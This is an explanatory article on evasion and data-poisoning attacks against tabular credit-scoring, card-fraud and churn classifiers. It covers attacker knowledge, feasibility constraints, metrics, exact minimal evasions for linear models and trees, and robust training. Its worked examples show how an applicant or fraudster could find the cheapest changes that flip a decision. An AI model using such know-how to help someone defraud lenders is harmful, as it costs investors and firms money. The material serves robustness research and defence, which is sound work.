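# Evasion and data-poisoning attacks on credit, fraud and churn models

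## The models, the two kinds of attack and the basic measures

Lenders, card issuers and subscription businesses use tabular classifiers to predict which borrowers will default, which card payments are fraudulent and which customers are about to leave. A tabular classifier takes a row of a table, with one named feature per column, and outputs a class, usually with a probability. People who would gain from a wrong prediction can cause one in two ways. In an evasion attack, they change the input to a trained model to get the prediction they want. In a poisoning attack, they change the training data so that the model learns to make the errors they want.

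Both kinds of attack are older than their use in finance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the evasion of simple spam filters to 2004 and the first poisoning attacks, on software that detected computer worms, to 2006. Much of the later research dealt with images, where a change too faint to see can alter the label a model assigns. Research on tabular data is newer and more scattered. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 53 studies to review across all fields of application, including finance.

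### Who gains from a wrong answer

A loan model takes one row of data per application as input. A much-studied public example comes from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses 396,030 of its loans, in a file with 28 features, including the loan's amount, term, interest rate and purpose, and the borrower's income, share of income spent on debt and number of open credit accounts. The median loan is $12,000 at 13.33% interest, and the median income is $64,000. The file also records how each loan ended. Borrowers repaid about four in five loans, and the rest were losses. An applicant whom an accurate model would reject gains if the model predicts repayment, and the investors who fund the loan bear any loss.

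In card fraud, each row describes a single payment: its amount, the product type, the card's network and type, and whatever the issuer derives from the account's history. The thief gains when the model lets the payment through. Frauds are rare, which strongly affects how researchers measure these models. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) runs the same attacks on four public financial datasets. Frauds make up 0.17% of the 284,807 card payments in one dataset and 3.5% of the 590,540 online payments in another. By comparison, the default rate in the Lending Club data is 20%.

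Churn means customers leaving. Each row of churn data describes an existing customer, with features such as time with the firm, contract type, services taken and monthly charge. The customer usually wants nothing from the model and may not know it exists, so the likely attacker is less obvious than the thief in fraud or the overstretched borrower in credit.

A customer with no intention of leaving gains if a churn model wrongly flags them, because the firm may respond with a discount. *CARRE* (2026), a system that pairs churn predictions for a telecoms company with suggested responses, uses the usual ones: price discounts, contract switches, automatic payment and added technical support. The attacker here wants the model to flag a false case, whereas in credit and fraud the attacker wants it to miss a true one.

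Such errors cost the firm money. *A Neural Network based Approach for Predicting Customer Churn* (2013) points out that inaccurate predictions lead companies to spend incentives on people who would have stayed anyway. The damage may go beyond the incentive. In a telecoms study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*, 10% of the customers in a retention campaign left, compared with 6% of a control group. A rival might also want a firm to miss customers who are about to leave, but it would need access to the firm's records.

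Published churn experiments tend not to test whether anyone would want the errors an attack produces. For example, in *Chaotic Variational Auto encoder-based Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), Reddy, Vivek and colleagues attack models trained on 10,000 bank customers with 12 features each, and count any fall in a model's overall score as success. This is a reasonable test of fragility.

### How the models reach an answer

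Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The logistic function then turns the sum s into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, large positive sums give probabilities close to 1, and large negative sums give probabilities close to 0. Training finds the weights that best fit past cases. The firm then picks a threshold to turn the probability into a decision.

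In an invented example, a model with two features computes the sum s = −1 + 0.08 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) − 0.25 × (income in tens of thousands of dollars), and the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.30. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debt payments of 25% has s = −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, which gives a probability of default of 0.50, so the lender refuses. Each weight has a fixed sign, so more income lowers the applicant's predicted risk and more debt raises it, whatever the value of the other feature. Anyone who knows the weights knows which way to change each feature and which change has the most effect.

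A decision tree puts each row of data through a series of tests. Each internal node, or split, compares one feature with a cut-off, for example whether debt payments exceed 20% of income. The result determines which branch the row follows, and the tests continue until the row reaches a leaf. The leaf holds a class, or a probability taken from the training cases that ended there. If 400 past borrowers reached a leaf and 140 of them defaulted, the leaf's probability is 0.35. The tree's output can therefore change only when a feature crosses a cut-off. With the 20% cut-off above, lowering debt payments from 25% to 21% of income changes nothing, but lowering them to 19% sends the row down a different branch.

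A single tree is easy to read but tends to fit noise in its training data. Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their outputs, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs for boosting. Zeng and colleagues include XGBoost in their benchmark because firms commonly use boosted trees for fraud detection in production, and they warn that tests on neural networks alone leave out much of what firms use. An ensemble has no slope to follow either, because a sum of step functions is still a step function.

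Logistic regression is still used in credit scoring because it is stable, easy to interpret and familiar to regulators. It can also rank borrowers about as well as more complex models. On the Lending Club loans, Niewzwaag and colleagues found that it scored 0.905, compared with 0.903 for a neural network and 0.906 for a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

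### Changing the input or changing the training data

In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and its weights or splits are fixed. The attacker looks for a version of the row that falls on the other side of the decision. For the invented applicant above, a stated income high enough to bring the probability under 0.30 would change the decision. The attack affects only the rows that the attacker submits.

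Poisoning changes how the model makes decisions. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, sorts data poisoning by what the attacker alters. Label-level poisoning changes the recorded outcome, for instance by marking frauds as genuine payments. Feature-level poisoning changes the values in the columns but not the outcome. Instance-level poisoning adds new rows. Any of these can shift the weights in a logistic regression. In a tree, they can move a cut-off or change the majority in a leaf.

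Attackers also differ in how widely they want the model to fail. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, which they class as an availability breakdown, from poisoning that causes errors on a few chosen cases. They treat backdoors separately. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input, which the model then misclassifies, so the attacker needs control over both training data and inputs. Their taxonomy also covers model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the parameters directly. This matters mostly where several parties train a model jointly, and much less for a lender that fits a scorecard on its own records.

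Attackers may be able to poison a bank's training data without editing the training file, which few outsiders can do, because firms retrain on what their systems have recorded. Suppose a fraudulent payment gets past the model and the cardholder never disputes it. The payment enters the next training set labelled as genuine, so the successful evasion is also a small case of label poisoning. How much this can change a model depends on how many such rows an attacker can produce and how the firm checks its labels before retraining.

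The usual defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the firm attacks its own training examples, keeps the correct labels and trains the model on the attacked examples, usually alongside the original data. Niewzwaag and colleagues, for instance, mix 80% clean rows with 20% attacked ones.

### What the attacker knows

In a full-knowledge (white-box) attack, the attacker knows the model and its parameters. If the model is a neural network or a logistic regression, the attacker can compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, and use it to choose which features to change. Hardly any real applicant has this knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a worst-case test, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, provided that both face the same limits on what they may change.

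A query-only attack, or black-box attack, assumes the attacker can submit rows to the model and see either a score or only a decision for each one. With scores, the attacker can tell whether a small change helped even when the decision stays the same. An attacker who sees only decisions learns nothing from most changes until one of them flips the decision. A loan applicant is usually closer to the decision-only case, though a lender that quotes different interest rates to different people reveals something between a decision and a score.

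Many attackers in published experiments fall between these extremes. They may know the type of model but not its parameters, or have data resembling the firm's own. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model to stand in for the one they cannot inspect, design attacks using full knowledge of the surrogate, and then submit those attacks to the real target. This works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

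Researchers use the labels more loosely than the taxonomies do. Niewzwaag and colleagues classify salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a share of the permitted features to extreme values, as a black-box attack because it needs no gradient. It also needs no queries. Dyrmishi and colleagues left methods based on random perturbation out of their review because the changes aren't directed at a goal. Testing a model's resistance to such noise is useful, but a fraudster who chooses changes deliberately should do better than chance.

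### Which records an attacker can produce

In image research, the standard limit on an attack is that the altered picture must look the same as the original. This test doesn't work for tables, because a row can be very close to the original and still be impossible. Dyrmishi and colleagues define a feasible row by which features can change, which values each feature may take, and which features must agree with each other.

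A mutable feature is one that the attacker can change in practice. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies self-reported income, repayment amounts, transaction frequency and merchant category as features that attackers can often influence, and date of birth and account age as features they cannot. In experiments, researchers enforce this distinction with a mask that blocks every change to immutable features.

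Deciding which features a borrower can change takes judgement, and research groups decide differently. Zeng and colleagues let the borrower influence loan amount, income, purpose and term, but not credit-bureau records. Niewzwaag and colleagues allow changes to income, the debt-to-income ratio, purpose and postcode, but also to the balance on revolving credit and the share of the credit limit in use. Lenders usually get those last two figures from a bureau, so a borrower can change them by paying down a card, but not by entering a different number on a form.

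That example shows a difficulty that does not arise with images. If a borrower really pays off debt, the risk of default may fall, and the lower score may be correct. A very slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but changing one field of a loan application can change the right answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the case of an applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed, which also changes the risk. In the strict sense, an attack changes the record without changing the correct answer. Researchers who experiment on stored data assume this condition holds, since they keep the original outcome of the loan as the correct label.

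The rule on permitted values requires an age to be a whole number within a human range and an amount to be positive. Categories cause the most trouble. Most models need numbers as input, so engineers replace a column of card networks with several columns of zeros and ones, exactly one of which is 1 in any row (a one-hot code). An attack borrowed from image research may well set two of these columns to 0.6 and 0.4, producing a row that no payment system could send because it describes a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

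Agreement between features is the subtlest of the rules. The monthly instalment on a loan, for example, follows from the amount borrowed A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = A · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

Zeng and colleagues' attacks on Lending Club data keep related fields consistent. For instance, the instalment must equal the amount calculated from the loan's size, interest rate and term, and a borrower's open accounts can't exceed their total accounts. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers the loan to $9,000, the instalment must fall to $298.93, or a simple check would reject the row.

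Such rules can help the attacker. The invented applicant from above, who earns $40,000 and pays 25% of it towards debts, might state an income of $60,000. If the debt percentage stays at 25, the predicted probability of default falls from 0.50 to 0.38, and the lender still refuses. If the row must be consistent, the debt percentage also falls, to 16.7, because the same debts are a smaller share of the larger income. The probability is then 0.24, and the lender approves.

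Researchers cannot apply these feasibility rules to some public files. To protect customers, the owners of the card-fraud file with 284,807 payments used principal component analysis to replace most of the original columns with mathematical mixtures of them. Outsiders cannot tell which mixtures a thief could influence or which combinations are impossible, so Zeng and colleagues use the file only as a control case, without feasibility rules. An attack on it can show that a model is sensitive to its inputs, but not that a real payment could exploit this weakness.

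### Counting the damage

Accuracy is the share of all rows that the model classifies correctly. Recall is the share of actual defaults, frauds or churners that it catches. When these events are rare, a model can have high accuracy but low recall.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 card payments, 50 are fraudulent. The model catches 40 of these frauds and wrongly flags 100 genuine payments. An attacker then alters the 40 caught frauds, and the model now misses 30 of them.

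| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 40 | 10 |
| Frauds missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Genuine payments passed | 9,850 | 9,850 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |

Accuracy drops by 0.3 percentage points, which a reader of a monthly report might dismiss as noise, but the model now catches only a quarter of the fraud it caught before. A program that approved every payment would be 99.5% accurate, which is higher than the model's accuracy even before the attack.

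The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. Here it is 30 out of 40, or 75%. A success rate means little without its denominator. The same 30 successes would give a rate of 60% if divided by all 50 frauds. If the ten frauds that the model missed without any attack were also counted as successes, the rate would be 40 out of 50, or 80%.

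Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked inputs. It equals one minus the success rate only if the model had classified those inputs correctly before the attack and both figures cover the same inputs. The model still classifies 10 of the 40 attacked frauds correctly, so robust accuracy is 25%, which is one minus the 75% success rate. Accuracy over all 10,000 payments after the attack is 98.6%, but one minus that figure is not the success rate. Studies often report robust accuracy over a whole test set, including rows that the model misclassified before the attack, and a reader who subtracts such a figure from one will overstate what the attack achieved.

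Recall is the natural measure when the attacker wants to hide, but not when a customer wants to be flagged to get a discount, because false alarms leave recall unchanged. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls in both cases. In the card example it falls from 29% (40 of 140 alarms) to 9% (10 of 110). In a churn model attacked by bargain hunters, it would fall even though the model still flagged every true leaver.

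The transfer rate, a measure specific to attacks that use a surrogate, is the share of attacks fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. If 160 of 200 altered rows fool the surrogate and 120 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 75%, but only 60% of the altered rows fool both models. An attack can therefore have a high transfer rate and still be weak if few of its rows fool the surrogate.

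A report of a success rate should also state the attacker's budget, which is the limit on how much the attacker may change or spend. Researchers often set the budget as a perturbation size, measured by the number of features changed, the straight-line distance between the old row and the new one, or the largest change in any single feature. The last measure is common in experiments with gradient-based attacks, where a budget of 0.1 means that no feature may change by more than 0.1 after scaling.

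How large a change of 0.1 "after scaling" is depends on the scaling method. Niewzwaag and colleagues scale each continuous feature to run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a tenth of its range. Zeng and colleagues measure numerical features in standard deviations, so 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Incomes in the Lending Club file that Niewzwaag and colleagues use have a standard deviation of about $61,600 and a maximum of $8.7 million. For these incomes, a tenth of a standard deviation is about $6,200, while a tenth of the full range would be about $870,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues remove implausible values before scaling, however, so the actual allowance depends on their cutoff. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test, not a model of what attacks cost. Other researchers measure the attacker's budget in money.

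In query-only attacks, the number of queries matters as much as the size of the change. A query takes a fraction of a second in a laboratory, but at a bank it may be a loan application with a name on it or a payment attempt that can get the card blocked. Dyrmishi and colleagues list rate limits, slow responses and detection among the obstacles to such attacks.

The remaining measure, AUC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case, such as a default, gets a higher risk score than a random negative one. The abbreviation stands for "area under the curve", because AUC can also be read from a graph. A model that ranks every defaulter above every good payer has an AUC of 1. A model with an AUC of 0.5 ranks the defaulter higher in half of all such pairs, which is no better than chance, and reversing its ranking would not help.

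An AUC near 0 means that the defaulter gets the lower score in almost every pair, so the score still separates the two groups very well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking gives an AUC of one minus the old value. Niewzwaag and colleagues produced such a case while testing attack strengths. They used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the model's error while staying within the budget, and at first they let it change any feature. At a budget of 0.4 the AUC was 0.07; the same scores in reverse order would have had an AUC of 0.93. The attack had pushed the scores of risky borrowers below those of safe ones, which random noise could hardly have done. When the attack could change only mutable features, at a budget of 0.1, the AUC of the logistic regression fell modestly, from 0.904 to 0.862.

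A lender could not benefit from reversing the scores, because it would need to know which rows had been attacked, and most rows in a real portfolio are honest. Suppose that half of the defaulters attack and end up with an AUC of 0.1 against the good payers, while the other half do not attack and keep an AUC of 0.9. The AUC for the whole portfolio is the average, 0.5. An overall AUC of 0.5 can therefore occur either because the scores are noise everywhere or because the ranking is intact for some defaulters and reversed for others.

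For very rare events, Zeng and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) to AUC. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positive cases in the dataset, which is about 0.0017 for their card payments and 0.20 for their loans. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore far above chance for the payments but a weak result for the loans.

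Papers can use the same name for different measures. Reddy and colleagues use "AUC" for the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of negative cases that the model correctly passes. Others call this average balanced accuracy. It depends on the threshold, and in the card example it would go from 0.895 to 0.595. Many of their values after an attack are close to 0.5. Under the pairwise definition of AUC, a value of 0.5 would mean that the model's ranking carries no information. Under their definition, a model also gets exactly 0.5 if it puts every row in the same class, which can happen when its scores still rank the cases well but the threshold is in the wrong place.

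## What can be proved about evading a linear score or a decision tree

When an attack fails in an experiment, the model may be hard to evade or the attack may have been poor. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) therefore separate the search for successful attacks from verification, which alone can establish that none exists. For logistic regression, a one-line formula gives the smallest change that alters a decision. For a single decision tree, checking every leaf gives the same result. Ensembles are much harder, although solvers can often handle them. These results assume full knowledge of the model, so they give the least that any attacker must change or spend.

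### The distance from a linear score to its threshold

The score of a logistic regression is s = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is a constant. In this section a high score favours the applicant, and b includes the threshold, so the lender approves when s is zero or more. The earlier lender's rule of refusing anyone with a default probability above 0.30 fits this form after a change of sign and a shift of 0.85.

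If an applicant changes the features by δ₁, …, δₙ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, whatever the original feature values. A refused applicant needs changes that make this sum equal |s|. Which of these changes are smallest depends on how we measure size.

If the size of a change is measured by the largest move in any single feature, a limit of ε lets feature i add at most |wᵢ|ε to the score, and all the features together add at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The smallest sufficient ε is therefore |s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The applicant reaches the threshold by moving every feature by that amount in the direction that raises the score.

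If size means the sum of the absolute changes to all features, each unit of change in feature i moves the score by up to |wᵢ|. An attacker can do no better than changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the distance is |s| divided by that absolute weight.

For straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to the length of the change times the Euclidean norm of the weights, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). A change proportional to the weights reaches that limit, so the minimum distance is |s|/‖w‖.

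In an invented example, a linear score has weights of 0.8 for income, −1.2 for debt ratio and −0.5 for card use, with each feature measured in standard deviations, and an applicant scores −0.6.

| Measure of size | Calculation | Distance | Changes in income, debt ratio, card use | Distance if the debt ratio is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.6 / 1.53 | 0.39 | +0.21, −0.31, −0.13 | 0.64 |
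| Largest single change | 0.6 / 2.5 | 0.24 | +0.24, −0.24, −0.24 | 0.46 |
| Total change | 0.6 / 1.2 | 0.50 | 0, −0.50, 0 | 0.75 |

In the last column, the lender verifies the debt ratio, so the applicant cannot change it. Its weight drops out of the calculation, and the largest single change needed rises from 0.24 to 0.46. Limits on a feature's range also force larger changes in the other features. If the applicant can change all three features but card use can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches zero, card use contributes 0.05 points and the other two must supply the remaining 0.55, which takes a change of 0.275 in each.

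None of these three measures accounts for the cost of a change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that cost should be the main limit on an attack on tabular data, because distance has no sensible value for a change such as paying from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. For a linear score, if changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ, each unit of money spent on it moves the score by |wᵢ|/cᵢ points, so the most cost-effective feature to change is the one with the highest ratio.

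Suppose the costs per unit of change are 2 for income, 4 for debt ratio and 1 for card use. The ratios of weight to cost are then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so card use gives the most points per unit of cost despite having the smallest weight. Reaching the threshold costs 1.2 through card use, 1.5 through income and 2.0 through debt ratio. If card use can fall by only 0.8, the applicant gains 0.4 points there at a cost of 0.8 and the other 0.2 points from income at a cost of 0.5, for a total of 1.3. Changing features in descending order of ratio is always optimal when each feature's cost is proportional to the size of the change. It can fail when changing a feature at all carries a fixed cost, because the attacker must then choose the whole set of features at once.

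The formulas also give guarantees. If no feature can change by more than 0.1, no applicant in the example can gain more than 0.25 points, so everyone with a score below −0.25 stays refused. Applying this test to each row of a dataset gives the exact robust accuracy without running an attack.

Two equally accurate logistic regressions can differ in how easy they are to evade. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained two such models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. One was trained with a penalty that drives many weights to zero, and the other with a penalty that spreads weight across features. Both had an error rate of 1.5%, but the first was considerably easier to evade because a few pixels carried large weights.

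### What gradient attacks do to a linear score

Most gradient attacks come from research on neural networks, which have no such formula. A reader can follow these attacks by hand on a linear score.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the model's loss, its error measured against the correct label, changes with each feature. It keeps only the signs and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

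x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

For logistic regression, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a number that depends on the row, so its signs either all match those of the weights or are all reversed. For an applicant whom the lender should refuse, FGSM raises income and lowers the debt ratio and card use. In the example, a budget of 0.1 raises the score only to −0.35, a budget of 0.24 brings it to zero, and a budget of 0.5 raises it to 0.65, well past the threshold. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change.

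FGSM is exact on logistic regression, meaning that no other attack does more damage within the same limit on the largest change to any one input. On a neural network it is an approximation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) demonstrates the attack on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raises the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Small weights on hundreds of pixels add up to a large sum, but a loan table with a few dozen columns gives the attacker fewer terms to add.

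*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) explains that the attack is not the smallest by other measures. In the example, three changes of 0.24 have a Euclidean length of 0.42, while the shortest change that would succeed has a length of 0.39.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with many small ones. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and pulls any feature that has gone past the budget back to the limit. This helps against a neural network, where the gradient changes as the row moves. On a linear score the gradient's signs never change, so PGD ends at the same point FGSM reaches in one step. With a budget of 0.24 and steps of 0.05, each feature's total change under PGD is 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and finally 0.24, where the budget stops it.

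The two attacks therefore give the same result on a linear model if they have the same budget and PGD's steps are enough to use it up. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget, in which case it may have to move up to twice as far. If the two attacks give different results on a logistic regression, the likely causes are unequal budgets, too few steps, or different handling of masks and rounding.

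*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a method that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, with no fixed budget. The method replaces the model near the current row with a linear approximation, applies the Euclidean formula above, moves the row, and repeats until the label changes. If the model is already linear, the approximation is exact and one step reaches the threshold, so the method lengthens the change by 2% to cross it. On neural networks, DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, though on image classifiers its changes were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's. The paper also derives versions for other measures of size. When size is measured by the largest change to any one feature, the formula again divides by the sum of the absolute weights.

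Because the worst attack on a logistic regression has a formula, so does adversarial training. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, the ordinary loss on a row is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The worst attack within a budget of ε lowers ys by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−ys + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)))

A lender can minimise this directly, without generating attacked rows. The extra term penalises large weights, but it has little effect on rows that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin. The weights of any features that applicants cannot alter drop out of the sum, so training can shift weight towards those features.

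### Each leaf of a tree is a box

The tests on the path to a leaf restrict each feature to an interval, which may be unbounded, so the rows that reach that leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. These boxes do not overlap, and together they cover every possible row.

An applicant has card use of 0.63, meaning 63% of the credit limit, and an income of 28 (in thousands). The lender's tree refuses anyone with card use above 0.60 and income below 30. It has three leaves:

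| Leaf | Decision | Change this applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Card use at most 0.60, any income | Approve | Card use down by 0.03 |
| Card use above 0.60, income below 30 | Refuse | None: the applicant is here |
| Card use above 0.60, income at least 30 | Approve | Income up by 2 |

An attacker can move a row into a box at the lowest cost by shifting each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearest edge and leaving the others alone. The total cost is the sum of the costs of those shifts, which can differ by feature. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) prove this in *CERBO* for any additive cost, including cases where a feature cannot change or can change in only one direction. An attacker can therefore find the lowest-cost evasion of a single tree by checking the box of every leaf with the other label.

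Which box is nearest depends on how the features are scaled. If card use runs from 0 to 1 and income from 0 to 200, scaling both to the same range makes the card-use move 0.03 and the income move 0.01, so the income move is smaller. If the lender removes incomes above 50 before scaling, the income move becomes 0.04 and the card-use move is smaller. If the lender verifies income, the applicant can only use the card-use move.

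Gradient attacks don't work on a decision tree because the slope is zero everywhere inside a box. FGSM would leave this applicant unchanged even though the boundary is 0.03 away, so a failed gradient attack is not evidence that a tree is robust. Gradient attacks fail on random forests and XGBoost for the same reason, so *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses attacks based on the model's scores instead.

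A tree's confidence does not measure how far a row is from the decision boundary. In logistic regression, an applicant with a very low score is further from the boundary than one with a score just below zero. In a tree, a leaf with a default probability of 0.95 may be right next to one with 0.05, so a tiny change can move a row from one to the other.

### Why ensembles are hard and how to solve them anyway

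An ensemble adds up the values of one leaf from each tree. Its output is still constant on boxes, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses this to measure how much of the input space meets a robustness or fairness requirement. But each box is now the overlap of one leaf from every tree, so a hundred trees with eight leaves each give 8¹⁰⁰ combinations. Many are empty, because one tree may require card use below 0.40 while another requires it above 0.60, but there are usually still too many left to list.

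Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm solves the evasion problem for every tree ensemble, unless P equals NP. They start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which you must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C". They build one tree per clause and let a feature above 0.5 stand for "true". Only one path through each tree makes its clause false. That path ends in a leaf with the value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf has the value 1.

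With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them scores 13. If one clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding any input with a positive score therefore amounts to solving the 3-SAT problem, whatever measure of distance the attacker uses. The proof concerns the worst case, so the ensembles that firms train may be far easier to evade.

For those, Kantchelian and colleagues translate the search into a mixed-integer linear program: a linear cost to minimise, subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In the small tree above, let p be 1 if card use is at most 0.60 and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if income is below 30 and 0 otherwise. Let A, B and C be 1 for the leaf that the altered row reaches, in the order of the table, and 0 for the others. With the value 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and the first set of scaled distances, the program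 is:

- minimise 0.03p + 0.01(1 − q)
- A + B + C = 1, so the row reaches exactly one leaf
- A = p, B ≤ q and C ≤ 1 − q, so the leaf agrees with the tests
- A − B + C ≥ 0, so the decision is approval

The applicant starts at p = 0 and q = 1, which forces B = 1 and violates the last constraint. Raising income so that q = 0 satisfies the constraint at the lowest cost, 0.01.

In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, but trees that use the same cut-off share the variable for it. Further constraints keep the cut-off variables consistent, so that if card use is below 0.40, it is also below 0.60. The last constraint adds up the leaf values of all the trees. The program can also include feasibility rules, such as an equation that keeps a one-hot code valid.

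A solver then works by branch and bound. It fixes some of the whole-number variables, lets the others take fractional values to get a quick lower limit on the objective, and discards every branch whose limit is higher than the objective value of the best evasion found so far. If it finishes with a solution, that solution is the evasion with the lowest objective value. If it reports that the constraints have no solution, no evasion exists, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) stresses. The objective can be any linear function, so it can assign a cost to changing each feature or measure a distance.

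Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) found in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that verification time grows steeply, perhaps exponentially, with both the depth and the number of trees. Verifying their models took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds per test set, and random forests generally took about ten times as long as boosted trees. According to *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025), Cascioli and colleagues (2024) made repeated attacks on the same ensemble faster.

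Exact results on ensembles vary. In Kantchelian and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests were the easiest models to evade by every measure of distance, despite error rates of 0.25% or less. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, solved the same kind of program for models that detect malicious network traffic. The attacker could alter 42 of 82 features by up to half a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. Zaro proved that a random forest would still detect at least 98.8% of the sampled attacks, and XGBoost at least 99.3%. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that this is because many splits use features the attacker can't control.

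### Training trees to resist evasion

An ordinary tree grows by choosing, at each split, the cut-off that best separates the classes. Robust methods choose the cut-off that separates them best after an attack. A row within the attacker's budget of the cut-off could land on either side, so the method counts it on the side where it does the most harm. Suppose a cut-off of 0.60 perfectly separates 50 defaulters with card use of 0.61 to 0.64 from 50 good payers with 0.56 to 0.59. With a budget of 0.05, all 100 can cross, so the split is worthless. A cut-off on another feature is better if it misplaces ten rows but has none within the budget.

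Groot, a method by Vos and Verwer, finds the best split of this kind exactly and quickly. A method by Chen and colleagues uses a faster approximation, which works in random forests ("Robust RF") and in boosting ("Robust Trees"). Both methods choose one split at a time, so neither guarantees the best tree overall. Vidal and Ferry describe exact methods, also by Vos and Verwer, that optimise the whole tree by integer programming or a related technique. These provably find the best tree of a given size for the training data and the chosen budget, but they need a lot of computation.

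A repair that takes less computation keeps the splits and changes only the labels of the leaves. If a defaulter and a good payer can both reach the same leaf, no label for that leaf keeps both correct under attack. Finding the labels that leave the fewest rows open to misclassification under attack reduces to a graph problem with a fast exact solution.

Boosting needs a different guarantee because the model adds up the outputs of many trees. One approach finds the worst leaf that an attacker could reach in each tree and sums their values. In a fraud model, if this sum still indicates fraud, no change within the attacker's limits can get the payment past the model. The bound is safe but pessimistic, since a single change rarely reaches the worst leaf of every tree. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) credits Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) with provably robust training for boosted trees when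 the change to any one feature is limited. Gerlach and colleagues call their method Robust Boost.

Gerlach and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 German credit applicants and on 10,000 rows from IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments. They tuned each model for accuracy with and without an attack and verified it with the exact program. The table gives median results.

| Method | German credit: accuracy | German credit: robust accuracy | Payments: accuracy | Payments: robust accuracy | Payments: training time (seconds) |
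|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.20 |
| Groot forest | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.51 |
| Robust RF | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
| Robust Trees | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.14 |
| Robust Boost | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 |

On the payments, robust training makes a very large difference with almost no loss of accuracy, even with a tiny budget of 0.00015 per feature. On the German data it hardly matters. Both results need careful interpretation. About 70% of the German applicants are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would score about 0.70 on both measures. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class. On the payments, Robust Boost has equal accuracy with and without an attack, as would a model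 that gave every payment the same label. Without recall figures, we cannot tell whether Robust Boost did this.

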